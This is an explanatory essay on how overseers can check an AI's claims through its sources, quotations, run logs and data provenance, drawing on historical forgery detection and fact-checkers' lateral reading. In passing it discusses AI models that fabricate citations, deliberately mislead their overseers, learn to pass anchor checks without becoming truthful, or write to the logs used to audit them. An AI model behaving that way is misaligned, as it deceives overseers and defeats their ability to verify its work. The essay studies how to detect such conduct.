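# Checking an AI's claims by its sources and records instead of its arguments

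## What an external anchor is and why an overseer would check one

AI systems now write legal memos, medical summaries and whole research papers for people who could not have written them. A reader of such a text can try to judge its argument, or can look up the things outside the text that it refers to (a cited paper, a quoted sentence, a dated event, a log file, the origin of a dataset) and check whether they are real and support what the AI wrote. Historians, editors and courts have long checked people's claims this way, but there is disagreement about whether the method works on AI output, and whether it takes less effort and misleads less than judging the argument.

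### A report with 40 citations

Suppose the manager of a small town's water utility, an accountant by training, asks an AI whether the town should change the disinfectant in its water supply. The AI returns a thirty-page report advising against the change, arguing that the new chemical would loosen lead from old pipes. The argument depends on reaction rates and mineral deposits, which the manager can read about but cannot assess. The report has forty citations. Citation 17 is to a journal article on lead in tap water after a similar change elsewhere. Page 9 quotes a sentence from a regulator's guidance. On page 14, the AI says it ran a corrosion model on the town's own network, and page 20 relies on a table of pipe ages headed "utility survey, 2019".

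The manager is the *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether to accept an AI's claims. An *external anchor*, or anchor, is anything outside the AI's text that a claim points to and that someone could look up. The forty works, the regulator's sentence, the log of the model run and the survey are all anchors.

An *existence check* tests whether an anchor is real and whether the AI has identified it correctly. If citation 17 names an article that nobody wrote, it is a *fabricated citation*. A *support check* tests whether a real anchor backs the claim attached to it. If the article exists but contains nothing about lead, the citation is *unsupported*. *Content judgement* is deciding whether the claim is true by assessing its reasoning and substance, which here means doing the chemistry.

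### Why the argument is hard to judge

The manager can easily read thirty fluent pages and still have very little idea whether to believe them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from the premise that a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI that writes text) supplies an argument its user could not have produced. They point out that asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. So they look for things the user can check without seeing inside the model.

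Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid takes many attempts but confirming a finished one is trivial. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people who expect this pattern are thinking of problems whose answers are easy to check in the first place. Its counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter objected that in ordinary life reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The reply was that reviewers and investigators look efficient only because nobody requires them to catch everything. In the water report, the chemistry is hard to check,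 but citation 17 is much easier.

An AI's arguments can be too numerous to check as well as too difficult. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of using limited human attention to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content exceeds expert understanding. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A chemist who could follow one water report would be in the same position as the accountant if given two hundred, because there would be too many to work through.

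Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies the human version of this problem, which is how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He separates *esoteric* statements, which the layperson cannot verify, from *exoteric* ones, which the layperson can. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Statements can also change category with time. The claim that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 is esoteric now, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. In these terms, an anchor is an exoteric statement inside an esoteric argument.

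Goldman also distinguishes two kinds of justification for accepting an expert's conclusion. A listener has *direct* justification when they see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. They have *indirect* justification when they infer from how the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject. A clean set of citations gives the manager something closer to the indirect kind, because it is a sign of care but does not establish knowledge about lead. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of expertise, since a coached witness can have both. The warning applies even more to a language model, because its prose is polished whether or not it is right.

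### The ladder of questions

The manager can ask five questions about each anchor. It makes sense to ask them in order, because if an anchor fails an early one, the later ones are usually pointless.

| Question | For citation 17 | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Is there such an article? | A lookup |
| Is it the document the AI takes it for? | Do authors, title, journal and year belong together? | A lookup and a comparison |
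| Does it contain this? | Did lead rise after the change? | A lookup for numbers, names and quotations; understanding for paraphrase |
| Is it the right kind of source for the matter? | Is it a measurement study or a vendor's brochure? | Some knowledge of the field's standards |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Would lead rise in this town too? | Understanding of the subject |

An existence check covers the questions of existence and identity, which people often lump together with many other problems under the word "hallucination". *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) distinguishes a reference with a wrong year or lead author that still leads to a real publication, a reference that leads to nothing, and a correct reference with the wrong findings attached to it. Only the reference that leads to nothing is a fabrication, and telling it from a clerical error can take some care. *Do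 Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how invented references tend to look: a respected journal paired with a title it never printed, real surnames from the field shuffled into a new list of authors, an identifier in the right format that does not work, or a title that nearly paraphrases a real one. Each field looks right by itself, so the manager has to match the whole record and should give no weight to a familiar journal name.

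A source can support a claim to different degrees. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators judged whether cited web pages gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues sort citation errors by whether spotting them requires what they call semantic understanding. Errors that don't require it include a 30% that has become 50%, a swapped product name, a reversed finding and a standard term garbled into nonsense. The others include a result about Twitter restated as a result about all social media, and a source that supports only half of a sentence. Putting reversed findings in the first group is a little generous, since noticing one means reading the sentence properly, but the accountant can do that. It is harder to see that "after a similar change" covers a change in pressure as well as in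 chemical.

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction more sharply for law. It scores each citation in a legal report on existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the authority accurately, with its conditions and exceptions) and applicability (whether the authority supports this particular claim and doesn't just share its topic). It multiplies the three scores for each citation and averages the products over the report. A citation therefore scores zero if the statute does not exist, however well the AI describes it, or if the statute is real and accurately described but has no bearing on the claim.

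Whether a source is of the right kind depends on the subject. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) observes that a personal blog may be suitable for a question about cooking but quite wrong for a medical one, where another model might have cited a government health agency. The paper scores suitability with a grid of subject areas and publication types. Specialists in each area rated the cells, so later readers can look up whether a type of source is suitable without having to know the field themselves.

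No grid will answer the last question. All forty sources may be real, apt and accurately described while the AI has left out a forty-first that found the opposite. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related worry about truthful evidence, whose framing can still shape how a human overseer interprets it. The manager who reaches this point has to judge content, or find someone who can. (Historians divide their own work along a similar line, between external criticism of a document's origin and internal criticism of its meaning and credibility.)

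### Four kinds of anchor

The same five questions apply to every anchor, but which one is hardest to answer depends on the anchor. For a citation, it is usually whether the source supports the claim, since an overseer can use library catalogues and publishers' databases to check quickly whether the source exists.

A verbatim quotation makes even checking whether a source supports a claim mostly mechanical. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) contains an early example. The researchers suggested that people answering questions about a story with an AI assistant's help ask it for relevant quotations, then quickly search the text to make sure the quotations were real. The manager can search the guidance for the regulator's sentence in the same way, but a search for those words will miss the next sentence, which may exempt towns with pipes like these.

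To check a claimed event or action, an overseer needs a record of it. The AI states that it ran the corrosion model, so the manager needs a log with an entry for that run (existence), made on this town's network and not on the software's demonstration data (identity), with an output that matches the figure on page 14 (support). *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, shows that a reported number can appear in an agent's files and still belong to a different experiment, metric or run. It therefore recommends checking which run produced the number instead of whether the number appears in the files. Suitability, which is rarely a concern with a journal article, matters here because a log that the AI could write to is weak evidence of what the AI did.

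*Provenance* is the record of where a document or piece of data came from and who has held it since. The pipe table on page 20 has a claim of provenance in its heading, which attributes it to a 2019 survey. That survey may well exist in the utility's archive, but the table could be a later copy in which a person or program filled the gaps with guesses. Comparing the table with the archived file would settle this, provided the archived file hasn't been changed.

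### Two ways for a check to go wrong

A *false acceptance* is a false claim that passes the check. The opposite error is rejecting a true claim, as when the report is right about the lead but the manager throws it out because citation 23 has the wrong year. Measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, a human keeps challenging a fixed claim, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it at the first failure. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. They certify a review only if the chance of accepting a false claim is low enough and the chance of accepting a true one from an honest model is high enough.

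Even rare mistakes in checking add up over many anchors. Suppose that the water report is sound throughout, and that the manager wrongly rejects a good citation one time in fifty, independently each time. If a single failure sinks the report, it survives all forty checks with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the manager would discard good advice more often than not. Allowing a few failures fixes this but lets more false reports through. A *spot check*, which tests a sample of the anchors instead of all of them, strikes a different balance between rejecting good reports and accepting false ones. The manager may also be unable to trace an anchor, because the log is gone or the article is behind a paywall. Alfaqeeh and colleagues insist that failure to verify a claim is not evidence that it is false, and they send such claims to a human reviewer.

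A passed check is evidence only if a false claim had some chance of failing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that declares a conference schedule free of conflicts. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15, the entries clash whatever the AI answers, and an organizer who draws requirements at random from the full list has a known chance of finding the clash. Unlike the manager's claim, this one breaks down entirely into lookups. In the manager's case, an AI could be wrong about the lead and still cite forty real articles, and checking that the articles exist would never catch the error.

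### Three views

On one view, the overseer should check the anchors first, because the check takes little effort and a persuasive argument cannot make up for a missing source. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes AI answers designed for this check. They would be built around exact quotations from named authors, which a simple program can compare with the original, and would label the AI's own inferences separately.

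On another view, the overseer still has to judge the content, because an AI can cite real sources and draw a bad inference from them, and because choosing which outside signs to trust already takes knowledge of the field. Levy (2024) makes the second point in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he argues that Goldman's criteria for picking an expert help only people who already trust the right sources.

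The remaining view puts the records before either, because a log or a dataset can settle a claim only if nobody with a stake in the answer could have altered it. Its advocates would first work on how records are created and who holds them, so that the manager's comparison on page 20 uses reliable records.

Evidence can address the questions on which these views disagree. If existence checks are slow or error-prone, the case for starting with anchors loses its main support. That case is also weaker if real sources often fail to support the claims attached to them, since most of the checking then happens higher on the ladder, where it requires understanding. Cases of invented data can help show whether expert readers or outside records do more to expose fraud. Another open question is whether a model that learns to pass anchor checks becomes more truthful or only better at citing. Researchers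 also need to test whether people and AI judges make better decisions when they know which sources passed a check.

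## How historians test whether a document is genuine

Historians mostly rely on documents they did not see being written, about events they did not witness. Over several centuries they worked out which questions to ask about such documents and in what order. An AI's overseer can learn as much from some of their failures as from their successes.

### Origin before truth

*Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1904; first published in French in 1898) treats a document as the last link in a chain. Someone saw an event, formed a belief about it, decided what to write and wrote it, and copyists may then have altered the text. The historian has only the document and must reason back to the event, and an error at any point can spoil the conclusion. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from the laboratory boy's report.

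In *external criticism*, historians ask whether the text has changed since it was written, who wrote it, when and where, and what the author copied from. In *internal criticism*, they ask what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know. External criticism comes first because historians need to know who a witness was before they can ask whether that witness had a good view of a battle.

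Langlois and Seignobos treat a name on a document as only a presumption of authorship, usually strong for a modern document and often weak for an ancient one. The French mathematician Michel Chasles bought letters signed by Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene from the forger Vrain-Lucas, and believed the signatures. To test a document's authorship, Langlois and Seignobos examine the handwriting, the language, the set phrases and the facts mentioned. A manuscript in eleventh-century handwriting cannot contain a poem by Saint Bonaventura, who lived in the thirteenth. A supposed charter of the Merovingians, the early kings of the Franks, is spurious if it lacks the phrases found in real Merovingian charters. If a document correctly mentions facts that a forger could not have known, that establishes that it was written in good faith. They then search other documents for references to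 it. If nobody quoted a charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who ever saw it was a known fraud, it is probably modern.

External criticism therefore involves a lot of reading, but the critic is looking for signs of who wrote the text, not whether it is true. Someone who knows the phrasing of royal charters can reject a forged land grant without having an opinion on who should have owned the land. A similar shortcut would help an accountant who has to assess a report on water chemistry.

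Historians also have to find out where the author got the information. If three chroniclers describe the same event but two of them copied the third, the three accounts count as only one source. Historians can detect the copying from shared mistakes, as examiners do when two candidates who sat together make the same errors.

Langlois and Seignobos also warn against too much suspicion. The scholar Père Hardouin attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and clumsier critics condemned genuine documents. Langlois and Seignobos say that external criticism only removes documents that would have misled the historian, who still has to work out what to do with the rest.

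### Why a genuine document can still be false

*Authentic*, a word borrowed from the courts, refers only to a document's origin in Langlois and Seignobos. A letter that a general really wrote can still contain lies and mistakes. Once readers have confirmed the origin, they tend to relax and feel that doubting the document would be presumptuous. The chapter on "negative" internal criticism, which aims to weed out false statements, argues largely against this feeling.

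Official records can be false even when they are in the correct form. A clerk has to draw up the minutes of a meeting in a prescribed form, which makes them look reliable. But if the meeting broke the rules, the clerk writes that it followed them, and may misstate the hour, the place or the number present to make the minutes fit. A signature shows that someone agreed to the report, not that they were in the room.

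Tone is also an unreliable guide. The authors call the "accent of sincerity" an illusion, because a habitual liar may sound more sincere than an honest person who is unsure. Precise detail impresses inexperienced readers, but it is evidence only of the writer's imagination or nerve. The authors recommend extra suspicion of any very picturesque or dramatic account.

Their remedy is to examine each statement in a document separately. A deed of sale, for example, makes claims about the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price, and any of these may be wrong while the others are right. For each claim, the critic asks whether the author had a reason to lie, such as profit, loyalty, vanity or a wish to please the public, and then how the author could have been honestly mistaken. Perhaps the author had a poor view, wrote from memory years later, or gave a total that no single person could have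 counted. Some authors made a statement only because they had a blank to fill. The manual mentions reporters who published accounts of meetings they had not attended, and says that people who have the programme for a ceremony are tempted to write it up without watching it.

A statement is also more credible if it damages its author's own interests, if it concerns something so large and lasting that a mistake would be difficult, or if the public could easily have caught a lie. However, fear of detection restrains some people much more than others.

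The internal questions take far more work than establishing a document's origin. A critic can often settle who wrote a document just once, but has to repeat the internal questions for every statement in it, which the authors estimate means more than a hundred times a page. They say the questions become a habit with practice. That is reasonable for a historian who has spent years on one period, but it does not help an outsider much.

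### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

In the *Donation of Constantine*, the emperor Constantine, newly baptised and cured of leprosy by Pope Sylvester, gives the popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Someone forged the document in the eighth century, about four hundred years after Constantine's death. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

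Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440. Christopher Coleman edited and translated his work as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla had a stake in the result because he was secretary to a king of Naples who was contesting Italian territory with the pope. Nicholas of Cusa had made part of the same case about seven years earlier, but Valla's was fuller and better written, and it was the one that convinced people. The table follows Valla's order and separates the arguments based on outside records from those based on the document's own content.

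| Argument | What Valla pointed to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No emperor would give away half his empire, and no pope would take it | The ambition of kings, the interests of Constantine's family, the teaching of the Gospels | Content |
| No handover took place | No record of an acceptance, a ceremony, new governors or a later loss | Outside record |
| Emperors went on ruling the West | The historian Eutropius, and coins | Outside record |
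| Constantine was a Christian before Sylvester became pope, and gave the Church much less | The historian Eusebius, and a letter of Pope Melchiades | Outside record |
| The source cited for the grant does not contain it | The *Acts of Sylvester*, and old copies of a law collection | Outside record |
| A grant of this size would be on bronze or stone | Roman and Jewish practice | Outside record |
| The words and titles are wrong for the period | "Satraps", clergy as consuls, a golden "diadem" | Content |
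| Constantinople is already a leading bishopric | A later passage in which Constantine still plans to build the city | Content |
| Constantine writes like a priest | Echoes of the Book of Revelation, threats of hellfire | Content |
| The document describes its own burial | A statement that Constantine has placed it on Saint Peter's body | Content |
| The date is wrong | A leper would not have accepted a consulship | Content |

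Valla's argument about motive is his longest and weakest. He composes speeches in which Constantine's sons, the Senate and Sylvester himself beg the emperor to reconsider. These speeches show only that Valla found the gift implausible. Rulers sometimes do implausible things, and the popes of Valla's own time were quite willing to govern territory.

Valla's argument from missing records is much better. Missing records are evidence only where records ought to exist, and Valla takes care to show that they should. Historians could name the consuls and tribunes of Rome, the commanders of Athens and the kings of Persia, but nobody could name one governor whom Sylvester appointed, or say who took the western empire away from the popes, or when. He also cites evidence that they never held it. Eutropius, who went on campaign with the emperor Julian, wrote that Rome had never surrendered territory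 before Julian's successor did. Valla owned many Latin-inscribed coins issued by Christian emperors, but neither he nor anyone he knew of had seen a coin issued by a pope of that time.

Valla also did what would now be called a support check. His contemporaries knew the *Donation* through Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard collection of church law, where an introductory note gave the *Acts of Sylvester* as its source and Pope Gelasius as a witness. Valla looked up both. Gelasius had said only that many people read the *Acts*. The *Acts*, a common book that churches read aloud every year on Sylvester's feast day, did not contain the grant. The oldest copies of the *Decretum* did not contain it either, so someone had added it after Gratian. Anyone who could read Latin and borrow the books could have found this out without taking a view on the pope's powers.

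Outside records were enough to show that the grant in the *Donation* never happened, but scholars needed the document's language to date the forgery. Arguing from language takes more knowledge. In the *Donation*, Constantine decrees the gift together with his "satraps", and Valla asks who ever heard of satraps in Roman councils. He was right that the word did not belong there. Coleman adds that Romans began to use it for their own high officials in the mid-eighth century, which helps to date the forgery. Valla missed several clues of this kind. For example, he mocked the forger for writing *seu*, "or", where the sense required "and", but eighth-century writers regularly used the word that way. Later scholars compared such usages with dated letters and traced the document to the papal chancery, probably under Paul I, who was pope from 757 to 767.

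An outside record also misled Valla. To show what Constantine had actually given the Church, he quoted a letter of Pope Melchiades that mentions a palace and some estates. That letter is also a forgery, in Coleman's words "as palpable a forgery as the Donation of Constantine itself". Valla had found it in the same law collection whose text he was attacking, and he accepted it because it suited his case. His conclusion survived because so many of his other arguments did not depend on the letter. He also skipped an easy check at the end. The *Donation* is dated by a joint consulship of Constantine and Gallicanus, and no such consulship is known. Valla thought the date strange, but he focused on arguing about whether a leper would have wanted to be consul.

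Although the document was forged, the popes could still claim the right to rule central Italy because they had held it for so long. Valla therefore had to finish with a separate legal argument against that claim. Exposing a false source removes one reason to believe a conclusion, but there may be other reasons to believe it.

### Mabillon and the trouble with archives

Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, traces the formal study of documents to a weakness in ancient law. Courts and officials treated a document as authentic because a temple, public office, treasury or archive had kept it, not because of anything in the document itself. This rule saved effort and made sense as long as those places controlled what they took in. Eventually people began to deposit forgeries there so that they would pass as genuine, and modern forgers have done the same.

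Sixth-century Roman law introduced practical rules for spotting forgeries, and popes later added others. But these rules covered only the outward form of documents that the imperial and papal offices were issuing at the time. They were no use for judging a charter several centuries old, which was the sort of document that monasteries and princes produced to support their claims.

In 1675, Daniel Papenbroeck, one of a group of Jesuit scholars in Antwerp who were separating fact from legend in the lives of the saints, published general principles for testing old parchments. He then applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings and, in Duranti's account, wrongly declared a charter of King Dagobert I to be a forgery. This discredited all the Merovingian charters, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The monks could not defend the charters by pointing out that they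 were in the monastery's archive, because forgers had learned to manufacture that kind of evidence.

Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had worked at Saint-Denis, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. The name of the new discipline, *diplomatics*, comes from "diploma", a formal document. Mabillon sorted about two hundred documents into broad categories and compared their features. Duranti lists the features as writing material, ink, language, script, punctuation, abbreviations, formulas, signatures, seals, special signs and notes added by the issuing office. Dates belong in the comparison too, since each office had its own way of writing them. The forger of the *Donation* got its date badly wrong.

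Historians have to judge these features by comparison. An odd abbreviation, for example, is suspicious only if the same office did not use it in the same years, and the only way to know is to look at other documents from that office that nobody disputes. Duranti's fifth article in the *Diplomatics* series states the underlying assumption that documents of different kinds and dates are alike enough in form for a scholar to describe one typical, complete document and compare others with it. Langlois and Seignobos say that many forgeries have been detected by comparing them with documents whose authorship is certain.

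The method is circular, since the scholar needs charters already known to be genuine in order to recognise others. It helps if the reference charters come from several archives that had no common interest, because a forger would have had to plant matching fakes in all of them. If the reference set is small or comes from one interested party, even a perfect comparison can give the wrong answer.

### The Hitler diaries

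This happened three hundred years later to *Stern*, a West German news magazine. In April 1983 it announced that it had sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries, which it had bought for 9.3 million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them over about the previous two years. The cover story was that the diaries came from an aircraft that crashed near Dresden in April 1945 carrying some of Hitler's papers. There had been such a crash, but nobody could document where the volumes had been since. Gerd Heidemann, the reporter who obtained them, kept most of the money, so he had a financial reason to want them accepted.

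The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had written a well-known book on Hitler's last days, examined the supposed Hitler diaries for *The Sunday Times* in a Swiss bank vault. He had a few hours to look at shelves of diaries, letters and drawings. He pronounced the diaries genuine because of their quantity, reasoning that no one would do the work of forging sixty volumes when six would have been enough. The forgery took less work than he assumed, because much of the text was dull and Kujau, the forger, had taken a good part of it from a published book. The letters and drawings came from the same source as the diaries, so they were not the independent support they appeared to be.

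Trevor-Roper did consider outside evidence, but he did not check it. *Stern* had told him that tests had dated the paper to the right period, and that it knew who had rescued the diaries from the crash. Both assurances were false. By the press conference on 25 April he had changed his mind, and he told the reporters so.

*Stern* had commissioned a handwriting comparison in the spring of 1982. The specialists concluded that the same person had written the diary pages and the samples of Hitler's writing. They were right, but the writer was Kujau, who had forged both the diaries and the documents from Heidemann's own collection that were among the samples. The specialists had no reason to suspect this unless someone asked where the samples came from. Samples obtained directly from a public archive, with a record of how the archive had acquired them, would have avoided the problem.

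After the press conference, *Stern* handed volumes to the West German Federal Archives for proper testing, which required no opinion about Hitler. The paper glowed under ultraviolet light because it contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. The bindings contained polyester, which was also too recent, and an ink test showed that the writing was less than two years old. The government announced the result on 6 May, eleven days after the press conference.

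In the same eleven days, archivists compared the text with published sources. Kujau had relied on the first edition of Max Domarus's collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, published in the 1960s, and the diaries repeated its mistakes in dates and facts. Hitler could not have copied errors from a book published after his death, so these passages were as strong evidence of forgery as the polyester. The archivists read the diaries closely to establish where the text came from, as Langlois and Seignobos recommend, whereas Trevor-Roper had considered whether it sounded right.

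There was even a clue on the covers, where Kujau had meant to put Hitler's initials but misread the ornate lettering and used "FH" instead of "AH".

### What carries over to AI text

An AI's report has no paper, ink or handwriting to test, and its authorship is seldom in question. The manager of the water utility knows that an AI wrote the thirty-page report but doesn't know where its anchors came from, so the manager has to apply external criticism to the anchors.

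Mabillon's comparison of forms is much less useful for checking an AI's citations. The forger of the *Donation* gave himself away because he did not know how a fourth-century emperor wrote. A language model is trained on so many genuine references, minutes and tables that even its fabricated citations tend to look right, so the manager has to look each one up in a catalogue that the AI did not supply. Duranti (2004) is more hopeful about future records, and argues that the principles of diplomatics can guide the design of digital systems for making and keeping them. A utility could, for example, require an entry for every model run with the same details (who ordered it, when, and on what data), so that an incomplete entry would stand out.

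Length is even weaker evidence that a document is genuine than it was in 1983, when the forged Hitler diaries appeared. Konrad Kujau had to write those sixty volumes by hand, but an AI's user can produce another hundred pages of consistent detail with very little effort. The manager should give no credit for length.

Other habits transfer with little change. Valla's search of the *Acts of Sylvester* was a support check, like the one on citation 17. His argument from silence applies to the corrosion model, since a real run would have left a log, but not to a step that leaves no record. The handwriting comparison shows why the AI shouldn't provide both the claim and the material for checking it. If the manager asks for the regulator's guidance and the AI pastes in a passage, the manager should get the document from the regulator. The manager should also look for shared errors. If two sources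 give the same wrong figure for lead, the figure was probably copied, and the manager should count them as one source.

Internal criticism is harder to adapt, because its questions about vanity, loyalty and party assume a human author. But one of its rules fits well. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a second-hand statement has value only to the extent that it reproduces its source, and that anything added along the way is an alteration. The AI did not observe the lead levels in another town's water, so its summary of citation 17 is second-hand, and the manager does better to read the article. The rule does not help with the AI's inference from that town's pipes to this one's, because no earlier source made that inference and the manager has no original to compare it with.

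## The view that overseers should check anchors first

The argument for checking anchors first depends on lookups being easy, and developers could make them easier by changing how AI systems present their answers.

### Answers designed for checking

In May 2026 Raemon, a moderator of the discussion site LessWrong, proposed in *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* that developers build AI answers around this kind of check. Raemon expects AI systems to keep making things up occasionally, and worries that more capable ones will mislead people on purpose. Many chatbots already attach links to their answers, but readers have to open each link and find the relevant sentence, and Raemon suspects that they rarely do.

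Under the proposal, the AI finds a primary source and answers with an exact passage from it, with enough context to make its meaning clear. The passage can be prose or a table of data, and the AI may shorten it but may not make up any of it. The reader also sees the author's name and can expand the passage into the full document. A second, small and fast AI checks that the wording matches the original.

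This comparison has an advantage over asking one AI to grade another's reasoning because it takes no judgement. Both AIs could miss a plausible mistake about mineral deposits, but an overseer can open the regulator's guidance to page 9 and see whether the sentence is there.

The label includes the author's name because Raemon wants every claim to come with a human who is responsible for it. When one person quotes another, the label would name both. If the AI had taken the regulator's sentence from a newspaper, the manager would see that from the label and could read the guidance instead.

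A commenter objected that this works only if somebody has already written the answer at a level that suits the reader. Raemon agreed that people mostly want a language model to explain, summarise or reason, but said the AI could do this as well as quoting sources. It might give a quick answer from memory while it looks for sources. Another copy of the AI would then write an explanation from those sources and check that each claim has a source. The AI would label its own inferences and keep the quotations in view beside the text. For high-stakes work, a more capable AI would also search for evidence for and against the claim, again in exact quotations.

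This is a partial answer. In the water report, the claim that lead rose in another town would have a quotation next to it, and the claim that lead would rise in this town would be labeled as an inference. The manager would then know which sentences to check against the source and which to send to a chemist. But the AI would apply the labels itself, and a program that only compares wording cannot tell whether an explanation matches its sources.

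Another obstacle is that chatbots may be made to quote sparingly. Commenters believed that AI companies do this for fear of copyright lawsuits, and one reported that the instructions for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, kept each quotation under 15 words and allowed one per source. A quotation that short might include the regulator's sentence but probably not the exemption that follows it. The commenter who raised the problem concluded that outside developers would have to build the feature.

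Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools, including a button that checks whether a paper supports a claim and shows the two texts side by side. Another tool would trace a claim back through citations to the original data. Forethought's reason for starting with anchors is that citations and provenance are largely objective, while credibility is partly subjective, so a tool that rates credibility also has to win its users' trust. Readers could also treat AI text without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems cite sources.

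Forethought estimates the cost of a more ambitious tool that checks every sentence for misleading rhetoric, including misrepresented citations. It assumes 20 sentences per page and five calls to a language model per sentence, with each call using 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A thirty-page text such as the water report would use three million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. Under the same assumptions, checking only the forty sentences with citations would use 200,000 tokens, plus those needed to read the sources. Forethought also warns that mistakes could accumulate when a model follows a claim through many links.

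### What fact-checkers do with an unfamiliar page

Some people already check sources like this for a living. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The participants thought aloud as they worked on live sites, and they could search the web freely.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two American medical organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but half of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60 per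 cent of the students preferred the College.

The fact-checkers did well because they left the College's page early, after about half a minute on average, to find out who was behind it. One left after eight seconds, read the Wikipedia entry on the College, and returned to the article more than a minute later. He then recognised its advice against singling out any group as a reference to gay pupils, and said he would not have known this from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew call the method *lateral reading*, because the reader opens a row of new browser tabs to see what others say about a site before spending time on it.

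Another task used a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. The site described its parent organisation as a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research, but a public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had created both. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, compared with six historians and 40 per cent of the students. A third task asked participants to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security.

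| Task | Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bodies | Accuracy about the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Medical bodies | Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage | Accuracy about who ran the site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage | Time to find the parent organisation | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
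| Lawsuit | Quality of the answer and its sources (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit | Time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

(The times for leaving the College's page omit two historians and nine students who never left it.)

The students were fastest on the lawsuit, but many took the funder's name from a partisan site and looked no further. The fact-checkers spent longer choosing which search results to open and confirmed the name elsewhere. One historian went to the primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes in the court filing, which did not identify the funder. An AI that always prefers primary sources, as Raemon proposes, could make the same mistake, because the most original document may not contain the answer.

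The historians' treatment of references is a warning for anyone checking an AI's citations. Seven of the ten historians commented on the reference list under the College's article, where six of the ten references were to refereed journals, and the list made them trust the article more. But the list didn't distinguish the College from the Academy, because an advocacy group can cite real journals as easily as anyone else. Those six references would also have passed a check that they exist. The fact-checkers succeeded by asking what kind of source they were reading, which is higher on the ladder of questions.

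The study was small, and two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The researchers also chose the sites, and two of the three tasks used organisations whose own pages gave little idea of their reputation or funding. Lateral reading should do especially well on such sites. Wineburg and McGrew add that the method depends on knowing which outlets to trust, so it is much less useful to a reader who knows nothing about them. This is close to Levy's objection to Goldman.

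Later studies mostly tested whether people can learn the method. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a cluster-randomised trial across an urban school district, in which pupils taught lateral reading became significantly better at judging credibility. Across 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources, the average gain was moderate, and lateral reading produced the largest gains. But the results varied so much that a new course could plausibly have no effect. In one trial, researchers could no longer detect a difference between trained and untrained participants after two weeks.

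### Counting the details that someone could check

Lateral reading takes a few minutes per source. Some lie detection researchers have tried a quicker method, the *Verifiability Approach*, in which they count the checkable details a person offers but don't check them. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced it in 2014.

Nahari and Nisin (2019) explain the reasoning in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*. Liars want to include plenty of detail because they think it makes a story sound honest, but an investigator might check any false detail they give. They can get round this by adding details that nobody can check, such as what they smelled or how they felt. An honest person has no reason to avoid mentioning a friend who was there. *Verbal Lie Detection* lists what counts as checkable: things done with or seen by a named person, things caught on camera or in a photograph, and anything that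 leaves a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt.

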